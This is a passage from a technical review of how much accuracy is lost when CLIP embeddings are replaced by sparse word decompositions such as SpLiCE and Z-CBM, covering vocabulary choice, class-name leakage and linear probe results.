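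A rough calculation shows how meaningless random directions can rebuild an embedding so well. The dot product between an image embedding of length 1 and a random direction is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04. The largest of 15,000 such dot products is about four times that, roughly 0.17. The best-matching directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so their contributions barely overlap, and twenty of them together reach a cosine of around 0.6 with the embedding.

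The difference in accuracy probably arises because word vectors vary in the same ways as the class prompts, which makes them more likely to preserve the margin between two classes. Random directions capture all parts of the embedding about equally, so they shrink this margin along with the rest of the embedding and add noise that can reverse it.

The same calculation shows why comparisons need equal numbers of words rather than equal penalties. At λ = 0.2, the lasso would select no random directions for most images, because a best match of about 0.17 is too weak. At the same penalty, it selects 15 to 30 words from the word dictionary.

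The second control was the dictionary learned from MSCOCO images, which gave closer reconstructions than the words but lower accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues also learned a dictionary from MSCOCO captions. With few entries per image, it was more accurate than the image dictionary but less accurate than the words.

The learned dictionaries were at a disadvantage because they were learned from everyday scenes in MSCOCO and then used to reconstruct tiny CIFAR-100 pictures and ImageNet animals. The results were closer on MSCOCO itself, where the task was to find the photograph that matches a caption. Bhalla and colleagues found that words did best there with short lists, but directions learned from images did slightly better above 30 entries. The advantage of words is therefore clearest when the lists are short enough for people to read.

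### Later measurements on image classification

Ozdemir and colleagues tested SpLiCE on five datasets with CLIP's RN50 backbone, as a baseline for EZPC, their method for explaining CLIP's predictions. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) tested SpLiCE on ImageNet with CLIP's ViT-B/32, as a baseline for their method GRACE. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on two groups of classes for Ozdemir and colleagues, and ordinary accuracy for Peirone and colleagues.

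| Dataset | Classes | Measured by | CLIP | SpLiCE | Cost in points | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene | Ozdemir and colleagues | 0.362 | 0.282 | 8.0 | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 everyday classes | Ozdemir and colleagues | 0.408 | 0.270 | 13.8 | 34% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 objects and animals | Peirone and colleagues | 0.619 | 0.429 | 19.0 | 31% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 objects and animals | Ozdemir and colleagues | 0.530 | 0.300 | 23.0 | 43% |
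| CUB | 200 bird species | Ozdemir and colleagues | 0.474 | 0.070 | 40.4 | 85% |

The two ImageNet results are broadly consistent with each other and don't contradict the SpLiCE paper, in which Bhalla and colleagues also found ImageNet difficult and gave an exact figure only for 512 words. The CIFAR-100 results conflict. Bhalla and colleagues found accuracy close to CLIP's with fewer than five words, while Ozdemir and colleagues found that SpLiCE lost a third of CLIP's accuracy.

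### Scenes, everyday objects and bird species

Scene classification loses comparatively little accuracy in both sets of measurements. Bhalla and colleagues measured a drop of about 1 point on SUN397, and Places365 had the smallest relative drop of the five datasets that Ozdemir and colleagues used. A plausible explanation, which neither group tested, is that many scene classes have ordinary names, such as "kitchen" or "beach", and that the objects in the picture also indicate the class. A list with "stove", "sink" and "cupboard" favors "kitchen" even if the word "kitchen" is missing.

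The loss varies more across datasets of everyday objects, from none on STL10 to 9 points on VOC2007 in the developers' own results, and up to 14 points on CIFAR-100 in the later results. ImageNet contains both ordinary objects and closely related classes, such as more than a hundred dog breeds, so its average over 1,000 classes can combine a small loss on the former with a large loss on the latter.

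Bird species are by far the hardest. On CUB, the dataset of 200 species that Koh and colleagues used, CLIP classified nearly half the photographs correctly and SpLiCE about 9%, if both groups of species are weighted by size. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the words carry some information about the species. A classifier that always recognised the right group of 11 similar species and then guessed within the group would also get about 9%. Real errors are surely less regular, but this gives an idea of how much detail is missing. If two kinds of sparrow both decompose into "sparrow", "bird" and "branch" with similar weights, no classifier that uses only those words can separate them.

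The CUB result also shows how much the choice of classes can matter. SpLiCE scored 10.0% on the species that Ozdemir and colleagues call seen and 5.3% on those they call unseen, while CLIP scored 46.8% and 48.1%. The names refer to the training of EZPC, which uses only the seen classes. SpLiCE trains on neither group, so the difference in its scores must come from which species are in each. Some species evidently lose much more accuracy than others when words replace the embedding.

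### Finding captions and images

In retrieval, the system searches many captions for the one that belongs to a given photograph, or many photographs for the one that belongs to a given caption. Recall at 1 is the share of searches in which the right match comes first, and recall at 10 is the share in which it comes among the first ten. Unlike a class name in classification, which has to fit every photograph in the class, a caption has to fit one photograph better than similar captions do.

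Peirone and colleagues measured retrieval on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, and on the validation images of MSCOCO. All figures are percentages.

| Search | CLIP, recall at 1 | SpLiCE, recall at 1 | CLIP, recall at 10 | SpLiCE, recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 67.2 | 36.4 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Flickr30k, caption to image | 63.6 | 36.8 | 92.3 | 74.2 |
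| MSCOCO, image to caption | 51.9 | 32.3 | 90.2 | 76.4 |
| MSCOCO, caption to image | 47.5 | 29.9 | 87.1 | 73.0 |

SpLiCE loses 37% to 46% of CLIP's recall at 1, compared with 31% of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy in the same paper with the same backbone. It loses only 15% to 20% of recall at 10, so in many searches the correct match is still in the top ten but no longer first. For Flickr30k photographs, the correct caption ranks second to tenth in 39% of searches with SpLiCE, compared with 27% with CLIP.

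One would expect this pattern from a short list of mostly nouns. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns are by far the most common entries across their datasets, and that verbs and adjectives have smaller weights. The list "dog", "frisbee" and "park" distinguishes a photograph from pictures of kitchens, but it may not distinguish a dog catching a frisbee from a dog waiting for one. Even a longer list would have trouble with relations, because a weighted sum of "man", "dog" and "chasing" is the same whoever does the chasing.

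The fixed offset from the image average, μ_img · t, seems to be a minor cause of the loss. In a search from image to caption, each caption t has its own offset, which can push some captions up the ranking for every photograph. In a search from caption to image, all the candidates share the same offset, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. If the offsets caused most of the loss, image-to-caption search would suffer much more, but its relative loss in recall at 1 is only slightly larger, at 46% against 42% on Flickr30k and 38% against 37% on MSCOCO.

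The two groups' results are closer for retrieval than for classification. Bhalla and colleagues reported their 15% drop for searches among 1,024 MSCOCO photographs and captions, with about 50 words per image. They don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative loss. Peirone and colleagues measured how often the right MSCOCO image appeared in the top five results, and found a fall from 77.1% to 59.2%, a loss of 18 points or 23%. The number of words they used for this test is unknown and may be below 50, so a somewhat larger loss is unsurprising.

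### Smaller losses on video

The only later tests with a stated penalty and word count use video. Peirone and colleagues replaced CLIP with Perception Encoder, a newer model that also embeds images and texts in a shared space. Their vocabulary was 700 verbs and nouns from captions of everyday activities, and they set the penalty λ to 0.1 to get a reasonable number of words.

In EgoMCQ, the system matches a description to one of five first-person video clips. Replacing the full embeddings with SpLiCE decompositions of about 42 words per clip lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 79.0% when the five clips came from different videos, and from 37.6% to 34.6% when they came from the same video. Even the full embedding does poorly on clips from the same video, since guessing gives 20%. In Charades-Ego, the task is to recognise 157 kinds of action. SpLiCE used about 38 words, and mean average precision,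 which measures how well the system ranks the correct actions, fell from 31.3% to 26.9%.

These relative losses of 7% to 14% are far below the 31% on ImageNet. The fairly long word lists, the vocabulary suited to the subject, EgoMCQ's limit of five choices, and the different backbone could all have contributed, but the results do not show how much each one mattered.

Losses can also be uneven within one task. Peirone and colleagues compared each of two videos with a caption of the other and checked whether the resulting similarity agreed with human ratings. They report rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. With SpLiCE reconstructions, the correlation fell from 0.579 to 0.410 for the main subjects and from 0.444 to 0.319 for the location, but only from 0.511 to 0.506 for the main action. Captions that describe what someone is doing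 may contain many useful verbs and few words for places, which would explain part of this pattern.

### Why the figures differ

The papers differ in many settings at once, and they leave several of them out:

| Setting | Bhalla and colleagues | Ozdemir and colleagues | Peirone and colleagues, images | Peirone and colleagues, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP RN50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Perception Encoder |
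| Class prompt | "A photo of a …" | template not stated | template not stated | template not stated |
| Penalty λ | about 0.2 to 0.3 | "default", no value | not stated | 0.1 or 0.15 |
| Words per image or clip | 5 to 20, or 20 to 35 | not stated | not stated | about 42 and 38 |
| Vocabulary | 15,000 words and phrases from LAION | not stated | from LAION | verbs and nouns from video captions |

The scoring method has little effect on how much accuracy SpLiCE loses relative to CLIP, so the class split can't explain losses of this size. Ozdemir and colleagues put 80% of the classes in one group and 20% in the other, let the classifier choose among all of them, and take the harmonic mean of the two groups' accuracies. If every class has the same number of test images, ordinary accuracy is 0.8 times the larger group's accuracy plus 0.2 times the smaller group's. On ImageNet this gives 0.520 for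 CLIP and 0.286 for SpLiCE, a loss of 23.4 points instead of the 23.0 found with the harmonic mean. The biggest change is on CUB, where the loss falls from 40.4 to 38.0 points.

The lasso solver is also unlikely to be the cause. Bhalla and colleagues got about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the standard solver as with a faster one that handles many images at once.

Different prompts probably explain some of the difference between the CLIP baselines. On ImageNet, the baseline was 55.2% for Bhalla and colleagues and 61.9% for Peirone and colleagues, although both used a ViT-B/32. The two models have different weights, which may also contribute to the gap. Each paper presumably used the same prompts for CLIP and SpLiCE, so prompts should affect the accuracy cost much less than they affect accuracy.

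The backbone could matter more, although a direct test suggests otherwise. When Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE on OpenAI's RN50 with 10,000 single words, they found results similar to those on ViT-B/32, except that RN50 was much less accurate in general. A difference would be plausible because RN50 embeddings have 1,024 numbers, twice as many as those of ViT-B/32, so a few words may capture less of each embedding. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* supports this indirectly, using a different decomposition method. At every number of concepts, reconstructions had a lower cosine similarity with ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, than with ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512. However, cosine similarity doesn't predict accuracy well.

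The number of words is the most likely major cause, though the evidence is circumstantial. Ozdemir and colleagues ran SpLiCE's official code with its default settings, which fix the penalty but let the number of words vary with the backbone, the vocabulary and the images. Suppose that, after centring, the ten best words for a photograph have dot products between 0.25 and 0.40 in one model and between 0.15 and 0.24 in another. With a penalty of λ = 0.2, all ten start out above the threshold in the first model, but only some do in the second. The same setting can give a useful description in one case and only two or three words in the other. The penalty needs adjusting in practice. In the video experiments, Peirone and colleagues lowered it to 0.1 to get the number of words they wanted.

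Neither group describes a similar adjustment for SpLiCE on images. Both used it as a baseline for their own methods, and baselines often get less tuning than the method a paper introduces. SpLiCE's developers, by contrast, had an incentive to choose settings and datasets on which it does well. Their exact figures for decompositions short enough to read don't cover any fine-grained task, so they give a favorable picture of the accuracy loss.

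The vocabulary and the image average might also explain the RN50 results, though this is conjecture. For EZPC, Ozdemir and colleagues used several thousand concepts written by a language model, but they don't mention whether SpLiCE received the same list or kept its LAION words. Each backbone also needs its own image average, μ_img, and with a poor estimate SpLiCE would use some of its words on features that all photographs share. Neither later paper describes how it obtained the average.

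The fall in accuracy on CIFAR-100, about a third, is the hardest to explain. Empty word lists could be the cause: all images with no words get the same class, so if about a third of the lists were empty, accuracy would fall by about that much. A mismatched vocabulary or image average could produce the same fall, and we can't tell which it was without the average number of words per image. Fine distinctions between classes can't be the main problem, because the SpLiCE paper found good accuracy on the same classes, and it needed fewer than five words to do so, so short lists can't be the whole problem either. The backbone alone also seems insufficient, given the developers' own RN50 run.

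## How the choice of vocabulary changes the loss

A word decomposition can only use words in its vocabulary. In the worked example, the prediction for the Boston bull flipped because the vocabulary had no entry for the breed, and real vocabularies have similar gaps. In published experiments, switching vocabularies changes accuracy by a fraction of a point to about 7 points, with the largest effects on flowers and birds. A vocabulary can do especially well when it contains the class names, but it is debatable whether a class name explains a prediction or only repeats it.

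### SpLiCE's word list

SpLiCE's vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases in the LAION captions, after Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates. They allowed no two entries whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding has a similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings, because the lasso can represent such a phrase using the separate words. "Birthday party" is in the vocabulary, so its embedding has a similarity of at most 0.9 with the average of the embeddings for "birthday" and "party".

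Near-duplicate words would make the descriptions unstable. If "sofa" and "couch" had almost the same vector, the lasso could split the weight between them in many ways that fit equally well, and a reader would see two entries for the same concept.

Bhalla and colleagues chose the words in their list by how often people write them, not for any particular task. They wanted the list to cover everything CLIP could have learned, with as little influence as possible from experts or language models. But it leaves out rare names and any name longer than two words.

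The size of the word list seems to matter more than the source of the captions. On CIFAR-100, 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions gave almost the same accuracy as 10,000 words from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 words lowered zero-shot accuracy but left the cosine similarity of the reconstructions unchanged. This may be because the rarer half of the list included some class names or closely related words. The remaining words could then reconstruct the embeddings equally well but not distinguish between classes as accurately.

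### Class names and language-model concepts

To test the effect of missing names, Bhalla and colleagues added the ImageNet class names, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier", to the vocabulary. Accuracy rose substantially at the same sparsity, though they show the gain only as a curve. Much of SpLiCE's accuracy loss on ImageNet therefore comes from missing class names, at least with word lists short enough to read.

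Replacing the vocabulary with concepts written by a language model, which earlier concept bottleneck models had used, made both zero-shot accuracy and cosine similarity considerably worse on CIFAR-100. Such lists usually come from asking the language model for typical features of each class.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same ranking with a method that uses neither CLIP nor short lists. On ImageNet, using 20,000 common English words gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 points higher than using concepts generated by a language model, for each of four image classifiers. They attribute the difference to false associations in the generated concepts.

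The comparison may be unfair to lists generated by language models, because they are often much shorter. Researchers also often remove concepts that resemble class names from generated lists, whereas SpLiCE's list keeps any class name that is common enough. Sammani and colleagues removed class names from their common words too, so that difference can't explain their result, but the difference in length might.

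A more recent experiment suggests that a generated list can do nearly as well. Peirone and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for everything likely to appear in videos of human activities and got 414 concepts. They used these in GRACE, their trained decomposition method, to match descriptions to one of five clips from different videos:

| Vocabulary | Entries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 80.3% |
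| Verbs and nouns from captions, with related words merged | 700 | 81.4% |
| Verbs and nouns from captions, unmerged | 2,139 | 82.1% |

On images, GRACE's accuracy also changed little with the vocabulary, except on flowers. Peirone and colleagues compared a vocabulary of 15,000 entries from LAION with one of 18,490 entries from machine-written captions of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy with the ImageNet caption vocabulary was 0.7 points higher on ImageNet and 1.1 points higher on food photographs, but 7.0 points higher on 102 kinds of flower (32.1% against 25.1%). When GRACE also had captions to learn from during training, the difference on flowers shrank to 0.3 points, so the vocabulary's effect depends on the method that uses it.

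### Five million phrases

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried a vocabulary several hundred times the size of SpLiCE's. Their method, Z-CBM, needs no training on the task and has four steps:

1. A parser extracts noun phrases from four collections of image captions, which gives about 20 million. Filters remove phrases that are very long or very similar to others, and about 5 million remain.
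2. For each image, a search program finds the 2,048 phrases whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding.
3. The lasso assigns weights to these candidates so that their weighted sum comes close to the image embedding.
4. The prediction is the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity with that sum.

The search makes the method practical because the lasso takes about 49 milliseconds per image on 2,048 candidates and would take far longer on 5 million.

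Z-CBM's third step minimises nearly the same expression as SpLiCE's lasso, with a penalty λ of 0.00001, but it allows negative weights and does not subtract averages. The image embedding so still contains the large component that all photographs share, and some of the weights must reproduce that component instead of describing the picture.

The negative weights can be large. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier in a dog coat, the largest weight in absolute terms is a negative one on "maltese dog terrier". The next entries are "beige blanket coat", "white wheaten dog", "modern sofa" and "cosy doggy jumper". Subtracting the Maltese vector helps the classifier by lowering the score of a similar breed that is also an ImageNet class. But the phrase names a dog that isn't in the picture, and a reader couldn't identify the right breed from the other four.

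With the ViT-B/32 backbone, zero-shot accuracy over 12 datasets averaged 53.73% for CLIP and 54.28% for Z-CBM, so this bottleneck did not lower average accuracy. The exact gain is uncertain because Z-CBM's published results on the individual datasets average 54.52%. The discrepancy could come from a misprint in the 82.44% given for food photographs, which is 3 points above the result with any smaller set of phrases. Changing it to 79.44% would bring the average down to 54.27%. CLIP's accuracy of 24.5% on Caltech101 also looks wrong, since Bhalla and colleagues measured 90%. Z-CBM's figure is just as low, so the problem probably lies in the shared set-up and hardly affects the comparison.

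Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that Z-CBM can outperform CLIP because its reconstruction consists of text vectors and therefore lies closer to the class prompts than the image embedding does. On ImageNet, Z-CBM scored 0.8 points above CLIP with ViT-B/32, but 0.8 and 0.5 points below it with the two most accurate of the five backbones tested.

### What a larger vocabulary adds

Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran Z-CBM on ImageNet with smaller vocabularies. CLIP itself reaches 61.88% accuracy in this set-up. A negative loss in the table means Z-CBM was more accurate than CLIP.

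| Vocabulary | Entries | Z-CBM accuracy | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts written by GPT-3 for ImageNet classes | 4,000 | 59.18% | 2.70 |
| Phrases from Flickr30K captions | 45,000 | 61.52% | 0.36 |
| Phrases from CC3M captions | 186,000 | 62.38% | −0.50 |
| Phrases from YFCC15M captions | 2.20 million | 62.45% | −0.57 |
| Phrases from CC12M captions | 2.58 million | 62.42% | −0.54 |
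| All four sets of phrases | 5.12 million | 62.70% | −0.82 |

Going from the GPT-3 concepts to 45,000 phrases adds 2.3 points, and making the list more than 100 times longer adds only another 1.2. The GPT-3 concepts do worst even though they are the only ones written for these classes. However, this list is also by far the shortest, and it comes from a project whose filtering rules exclude concepts too similar to class names.

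The average over 1,000 ImageNet classes hides a much larger effect on tasks that require specialist names:

| Task | CLIP | Z-CBM, 45,000 phrases | Z-CBM, 5.12 million phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 51.8% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Car models | 60.4% | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Flower species | 63.4% | 59.8% | 63.8% |
| Scenes | 61.2% | 62.2% | 62.9% |
| Human actions | 59.5% | 60.7% | 61.5% |

With 45,000 phrases from captions of everyday photographs, Z-CBM loses 4 to 5 points of accuracy on birds, cars and flowers but none on scenes and actions. The larger vocabulary removes the loss on birds and flowers and more than halves it on cars. People who caption everyday photographs rarely write "sooty albatross", but a collection of millions of captions probably includes it and many phrases that describe such birds.

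Very large vocabularies also make accidental matches more likely. The closest of 5 million random directions has a dot product of about 0.22 with an image embedding, compared with 0.17 for the closest of 15,000, by the same rough calculation as for random dictionaries. Some of the closer fit could therefore come from phrases that have little to do with the image.

Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the phrases with SigLIP, a separate model that also compares images with texts. The average similarity between an image and its ten most heavily weighted phrases rose from 0.55 with 45,000 phrases to 0.65 with 5.12 million, so the larger vocabulary seems to supply phrases that fit better. However, the ten include phrases with negative weights. "Maltese dog terrier" would probably raise the average similarity for the terrier photograph, because the two dogs look alike, even though Z-CBM subtracts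 that phrase.

### Hundreds of phrases per image

Z-CBM's accuracy comes from lists of phrases that are too long to read. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the penalty by requiring more than 10% of the 2,048 weights, or about 205 phrases per image, to be nonzero on a sample of ImageNet images. They don't give the exact number, but an exact lasso solution generally needs no more nonzero weights than the embedding's 512 dimensions, so the count should lie between about 205 and 512.

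SpLiCE also matches CLIP on ImageNet when it uses 512 words per image, so a vocabulary of millions of phrases is not necessary with that many words. A vocabulary that large may still help with bird species and car models.

Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the penalty in Z-CBM from 0.01 down to 0.00000001 and plotted the resulting accuracy and sparsity on ImageNet. They describe a trade-off between the two but give no values, so there is no published number for the accuracy lost at a readable length of 10 to 30 phrases. Comparing their averages with SpLiCE's results at 20 words doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the two differ in other ways as well.

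A large vocabulary may help more when lists are short, because one precise phrase could replace several entries. Adding class names to SpLiCE's vocabulary had this effect on ImageNet, but nobody seems to have measured it for a vocabulary of millions.

### When a word is the class name

Suppose CLIP classifies a photograph as "bicycle" and the word with the largest weight in the decomposition is also "bicycle". The class score comes from comparing the image with "a photo of a bicycle", and the word's weight depends on comparing the image with "bicycle", so the explanation is almost the same measurement as the prediction.

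In the extreme case, the vocabulary contains only the class prompts and each image is allowed one entry. Leaving the averages aside, the decomposition picks the prompt most similar to the image, which is the class CLIP predicts. The reconstruction points in the same direction as that prompt, so the prediction never changes. The decomposition therefore loses no accuracy with a single concept, but it explains a prediction of "bicycle" only by showing that the image was most similar to the "bicycle" prompt.

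Real vocabularies contain thousands of other words, but keeping only a few words per image brings them closer to this extreme. As the sparsity penalty rises, words drop out until only the one most similar to the image remains. For a picture of a lemon, that word is more likely to be "lemon" than "yellow" or "fruit".

A good argument for keeping class names in the vocabulary is that SpLiCE is meant to describe what CLIP encodes. CLIP learned from captions in which people write "lemon" far more often than they list a lemon's properties, so it may well represent lemons as a single concept. Without the word, the lasso would have to substitute words such as "yellow", "citrus" and "juice", which might suggest intermediate steps that CLIP never computed. Removing class names would also make the description depend on the task, since the same photograph would be described with "lemon" when the classes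 are kinds of kitchen but not when lemon is itself a class.

Even when the vocabulary contains a class name or part of one, the other words can be informative. Bhalla and colleagues found that "lilac flowers" was prominent in the decomposition of ImageNet's monarch butterfly class, and nearly half of the validation photographs of that class contain purple flowers. They also found that curly-coated retrievers decompose into "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". These terms describe the breed quite well without its full name, although "retriever" is part of that name.

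The argument against including class names in the vocabulary is that people can't use them to check the reasons for a prediction. A birdwatcher can correct "orange breast" by looking at the photograph, but correcting "robin" means overruling the classifier, which requires already knowing the answer. Using the name bypasses the step where the model is supposed to infer the class from its properties. This differs from information leakage in the usual sense, because the word "robin" means the class and its weight contains no hidden information.

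Other concept bottleneck models use concept lists that have been filtered to remove class names. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) describes two rules for this. The first replaces a class name with the name of a broader category, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". The second deletes any concept that contains all the words of a class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" when carrot cake is a class. Both rules match strings, so they can't catch synonyms of class names.

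SpLiCE doesn't remove phrases similar to class names from its vocabulary. Yamaguchi and colleagues list this step as optional for Z-CBM and don't state whether they used it. Comparing either method's accuracy with that of a filtered model can therefore favor the unfiltered one.

### Taking the class names away

An experiment could measure how much class names contribute to accuracy. It would remove every class name from the vocabulary, along with its synonyms and component words, and rerun the decomposition with the same number of words per image. As a control, it would remove the same number of unrelated words of similar frequency.

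Both sides of the argument expect accuracy to drop, so the number of other words needed to restore it is more informative than the drop itself. If 20 words such as "orange breast" and "thin bill" are enough, the class name was shorthand for properties that CLIP also represents, and the description doesn't need it. If it takes hundreds of words, CLIP probably encodes the class in a way that short descriptions can't replace. Showing people the remaining words and asking them to guess the class would test whether those words describe it.

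No published experiment appears to do all of this for short decompositions of CLIP, but several come close. In one, which used SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in decompositions of celebrity faces, then asked whether each person was wearing glasses. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69, so the remaining words kept about half of the advantage over chance. Accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Removing the two words before running the lasso would probably have lowered accuracy less, because related words such as "sunglasses" could have taken over some of the weight.

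Sammani and colleagues applied the most thorough filter, removing ImageNet class names, the individual words in them, broader categories, related species and synonyms from their 20,000 common words. For "tiger shark", this excludes "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal". Accuracy stayed close to that of the original classifiers, at 73.9% compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 and 86.4% compared with 87.5% for the best model.

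This says little about short lists, because their method scores every word for every image. They map the classifier's image features into the space of a text model, and the score of class k is

score_k = f · (CᵀC) · t_k

where f is the mapped image vector, t_k is the embedding of the class prompt, and each row of C is the embedding of one word. As Sammani and colleagues note, if CᵀC is the identity matrix, the words drop out and the score is simply f · t_k, the score without a bottleneck. Thousands of vectors spread evenly over a space of 384 dimensions give a matrix close to a multiple of the identity, which ranks the classes in the same way. Even random directions should therefore pass this test. Its success shows that a dense bottleneck can carry the class without the name, but not that the remaining words describe the class.

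Some of the remaining words relate to the name rather than the thing. Sammani and colleagues found "Rihanna" and "lyric" among the words for the duck called a drake, because the text model associates the name with the musician Drake. They report that such mistaken associations contribute only about 0.01% of the score.

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, removed species names from a bird classifier rather than from a vocabulary. They trained the classifier so that its features matched CLIP's, then subtracted the direction of each species' name from the classifier's weights, one species at a time. On average, about 174 of the 200 species became harder to recognise when their own name was removed, though this count doesn't show how much accuracy each one lost. Tan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to CLIP's embeddings of species names, which are often too imprecise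 to identify the bird.

In some methods, removing a word from the vocabulary changes only the explanation. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a model that first learns its concepts from data and then labels each one with the closest word in a vocabulary. If "bridge" is missing from that vocabulary, a concept for bridges gets a less fitting label, but the concept itself stays the same. Removing the word therefore can't show whether the prediction depended on the name.

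Even after complete filtering, ordinary words can identify a class in combination. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the attribute labels that most concept bottleneck models use for the 200 bird species. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, and no two species share the same set. The full set of labels therefore identifies the species, and a model that recognises the species can predict all the attributes without using the parts of the image that show the beak or the wings.

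*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for such hidden class information. The test trains a classifier on only the concepts least related to the classes, then gradually adds the others, comparing the classifier at each step with one that uses the true concept labels. If the model's scores for supposedly irrelevant concepts predict the class better than the true labels do, the scores contain information that the concepts' names don't express. Applying the test to SpLiCE would require true labels for thousands of words, which don't exist, though a few hundred labelled words might be enough for a small version.

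Bird classification provides a rough benchmark for what properties alone can achieve. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the attributes that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The best one reached 37.5% accuracy, whereas published accuracies for widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict limit, because only one person labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels miss shades of difference. Still, if a short word list without species names did much better, the scores for its words would probably contain information beyond the words' ordinary meaning. A drop to about 37.5% wouldn't be evidence of a faulty decomposition, since the listed properties may not distinguish the species any better.

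## Linear probes trained on word weights

In zero-shot classification, a word counts toward a class according to how close its embedding is to the class prompt. A linear probe instead learns from labelled examples how much each word should count, which can recover some of the accuracy lost by using a short word list. It is still unclear how much accuracy this recovers, because the probe scores for SpLiCE on standard image datasets are too high and too constant to be ordinary accuracies, and later studies with trained classifiers give no matching result for the full embedding.

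### Three set-ups

One option is to train the probe on ordinary CLIP embeddings and then test it on reconstructions. The labels don't influence how the probe uses the words, so any drop in accuracy comes from the discarded residual. The condition for a prediction to stay the same is the one for zero-shot classification, with the probe's learned class vectors in place of the text embeddings. This test is demanding because a probe can rely on visual details that no class prompt mentions and that word vectors may miss.

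A probe can also be both trained and tested on reconstructions. It still receives 512 numbers per image, but it can adapt to the information the words preserve. If a_k is the learned vector for class k, word i contributes w_i (a_k · c_i) to the class score before the final rescaling. Words with similar embeddings therefore have similar effects.

The remaining option is to train the probe on the word weights themselves:

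score_k = Σ w_i β_ik + b_k

Here β_ik is the learned coefficient of word i for class k, and b_k is a constant for the class. This is a full concept bottleneck, since the classifier's only inputs are the word weights and every coefficient belongs to a named word. With 15,000 words and 100 classes, the probe has 1.5 million coefficients, compared with about 51,000 for a probe on reconstructions. It can give "poodle" and "spaniel" unrelated coefficients, but it overfits more easily.

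Zero-shot classification of a reconstruction is a special case of this formula, with coefficients β_ik = c_i · t_k and constants b_k = μ_img · t_k, apart from a common factor that doesn't change the ranking. With enough labelled examples, a probe on the word weights should therefore do at least about as well as zero-shot classification with the same words.

A linear probe on the word weights could beat a linear probe on the full embedding. If the word vectors are at right angles, each weight is max(c_i · z − λ, 0), which is what a unit in a simple neural network computes. The probe on the weights is then a small neural network on the embedding, so it can have nonlinear boundaries between classes, which a linear probe on the embedding cannot.

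### What labels can recover

The Boston bull from the worked example shows how labels help. Its photograph had weights of 0.40 for "dog" and 0.20 for "grass", which gave zero-shot scores of 0.32 for Boston bull and 0.44 for sheepdog. If photographs of sheepdogs typically have weights of 0.40 for "dog" and 0.45 for "grass", their scores are 0.32 for Boston bull and 0.59 for sheepdog, so zero-shot classification labels both breeds as sheepdogs. A probe trained on labelled photographs can learn to predict "sheepdog" only when the weight of "grass" is above about 0.33, which classifies both correctly.

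Training the probe adds no information about the breeds to the words. The probe has learned that sheepdogs in the training photographs stand on more grass, and it would misclassify a Boston bull in a meadow. High probe accuracy therefore shows only that the word weights correlate with the classes, not that the words describe them. If two classes produce the same words with the same weights, a probe can't separate them even with labels.

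### SpLiCE's probe scores

Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on CLIP embeddings and on SpLiCE's output for two datasets, and tested both kinds of probe on SpLiCE's output at several sparsity budgets. Each score is a mean over three runs, with a standard deviation below 0.005.

| Dataset | Words per image | Probe trained on SpLiCE | Probe trained on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
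| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 117 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | full embedding | – | 0.97 |
| MIT States | 4 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| MIT States | 7 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| MIT States | 27 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| MIT States | full embedding | – | 0.883 |

At face value, representing each image with three words lowers accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-100, and using four words does not lower it on MIT States. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE closely matches the dense embeddings.

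The CIFAR-100 scores are hard to believe as ordinary accuracies. In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues reported 80.5% for a linear probe on ViT-B/32 embeddings, and less than 90% for their largest models. Bhalla and colleagues used OpenCLIP's version of ViT-B/32, which has different weights, so a difference of a few points would be unremarkable, but the difference here is more than 16 points. Their zero-shot accuracy with the full embedding was 0.750, so the probe would have had to remove almost nine tenths of the errors.

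The scores also hardly change with the number of words. On CIFAR-100, the SpLiCE-trained probe scores 0.95 with both 3 and 117 words, and on MIT States all seven scores lie between 0.882 and 0.884. Three words leave out much more of an embedding than 117 do, so the predicted class should change for some images. A probe trained on full embeddings should be especially sensitive to this, because it may depend on details that the words omit.

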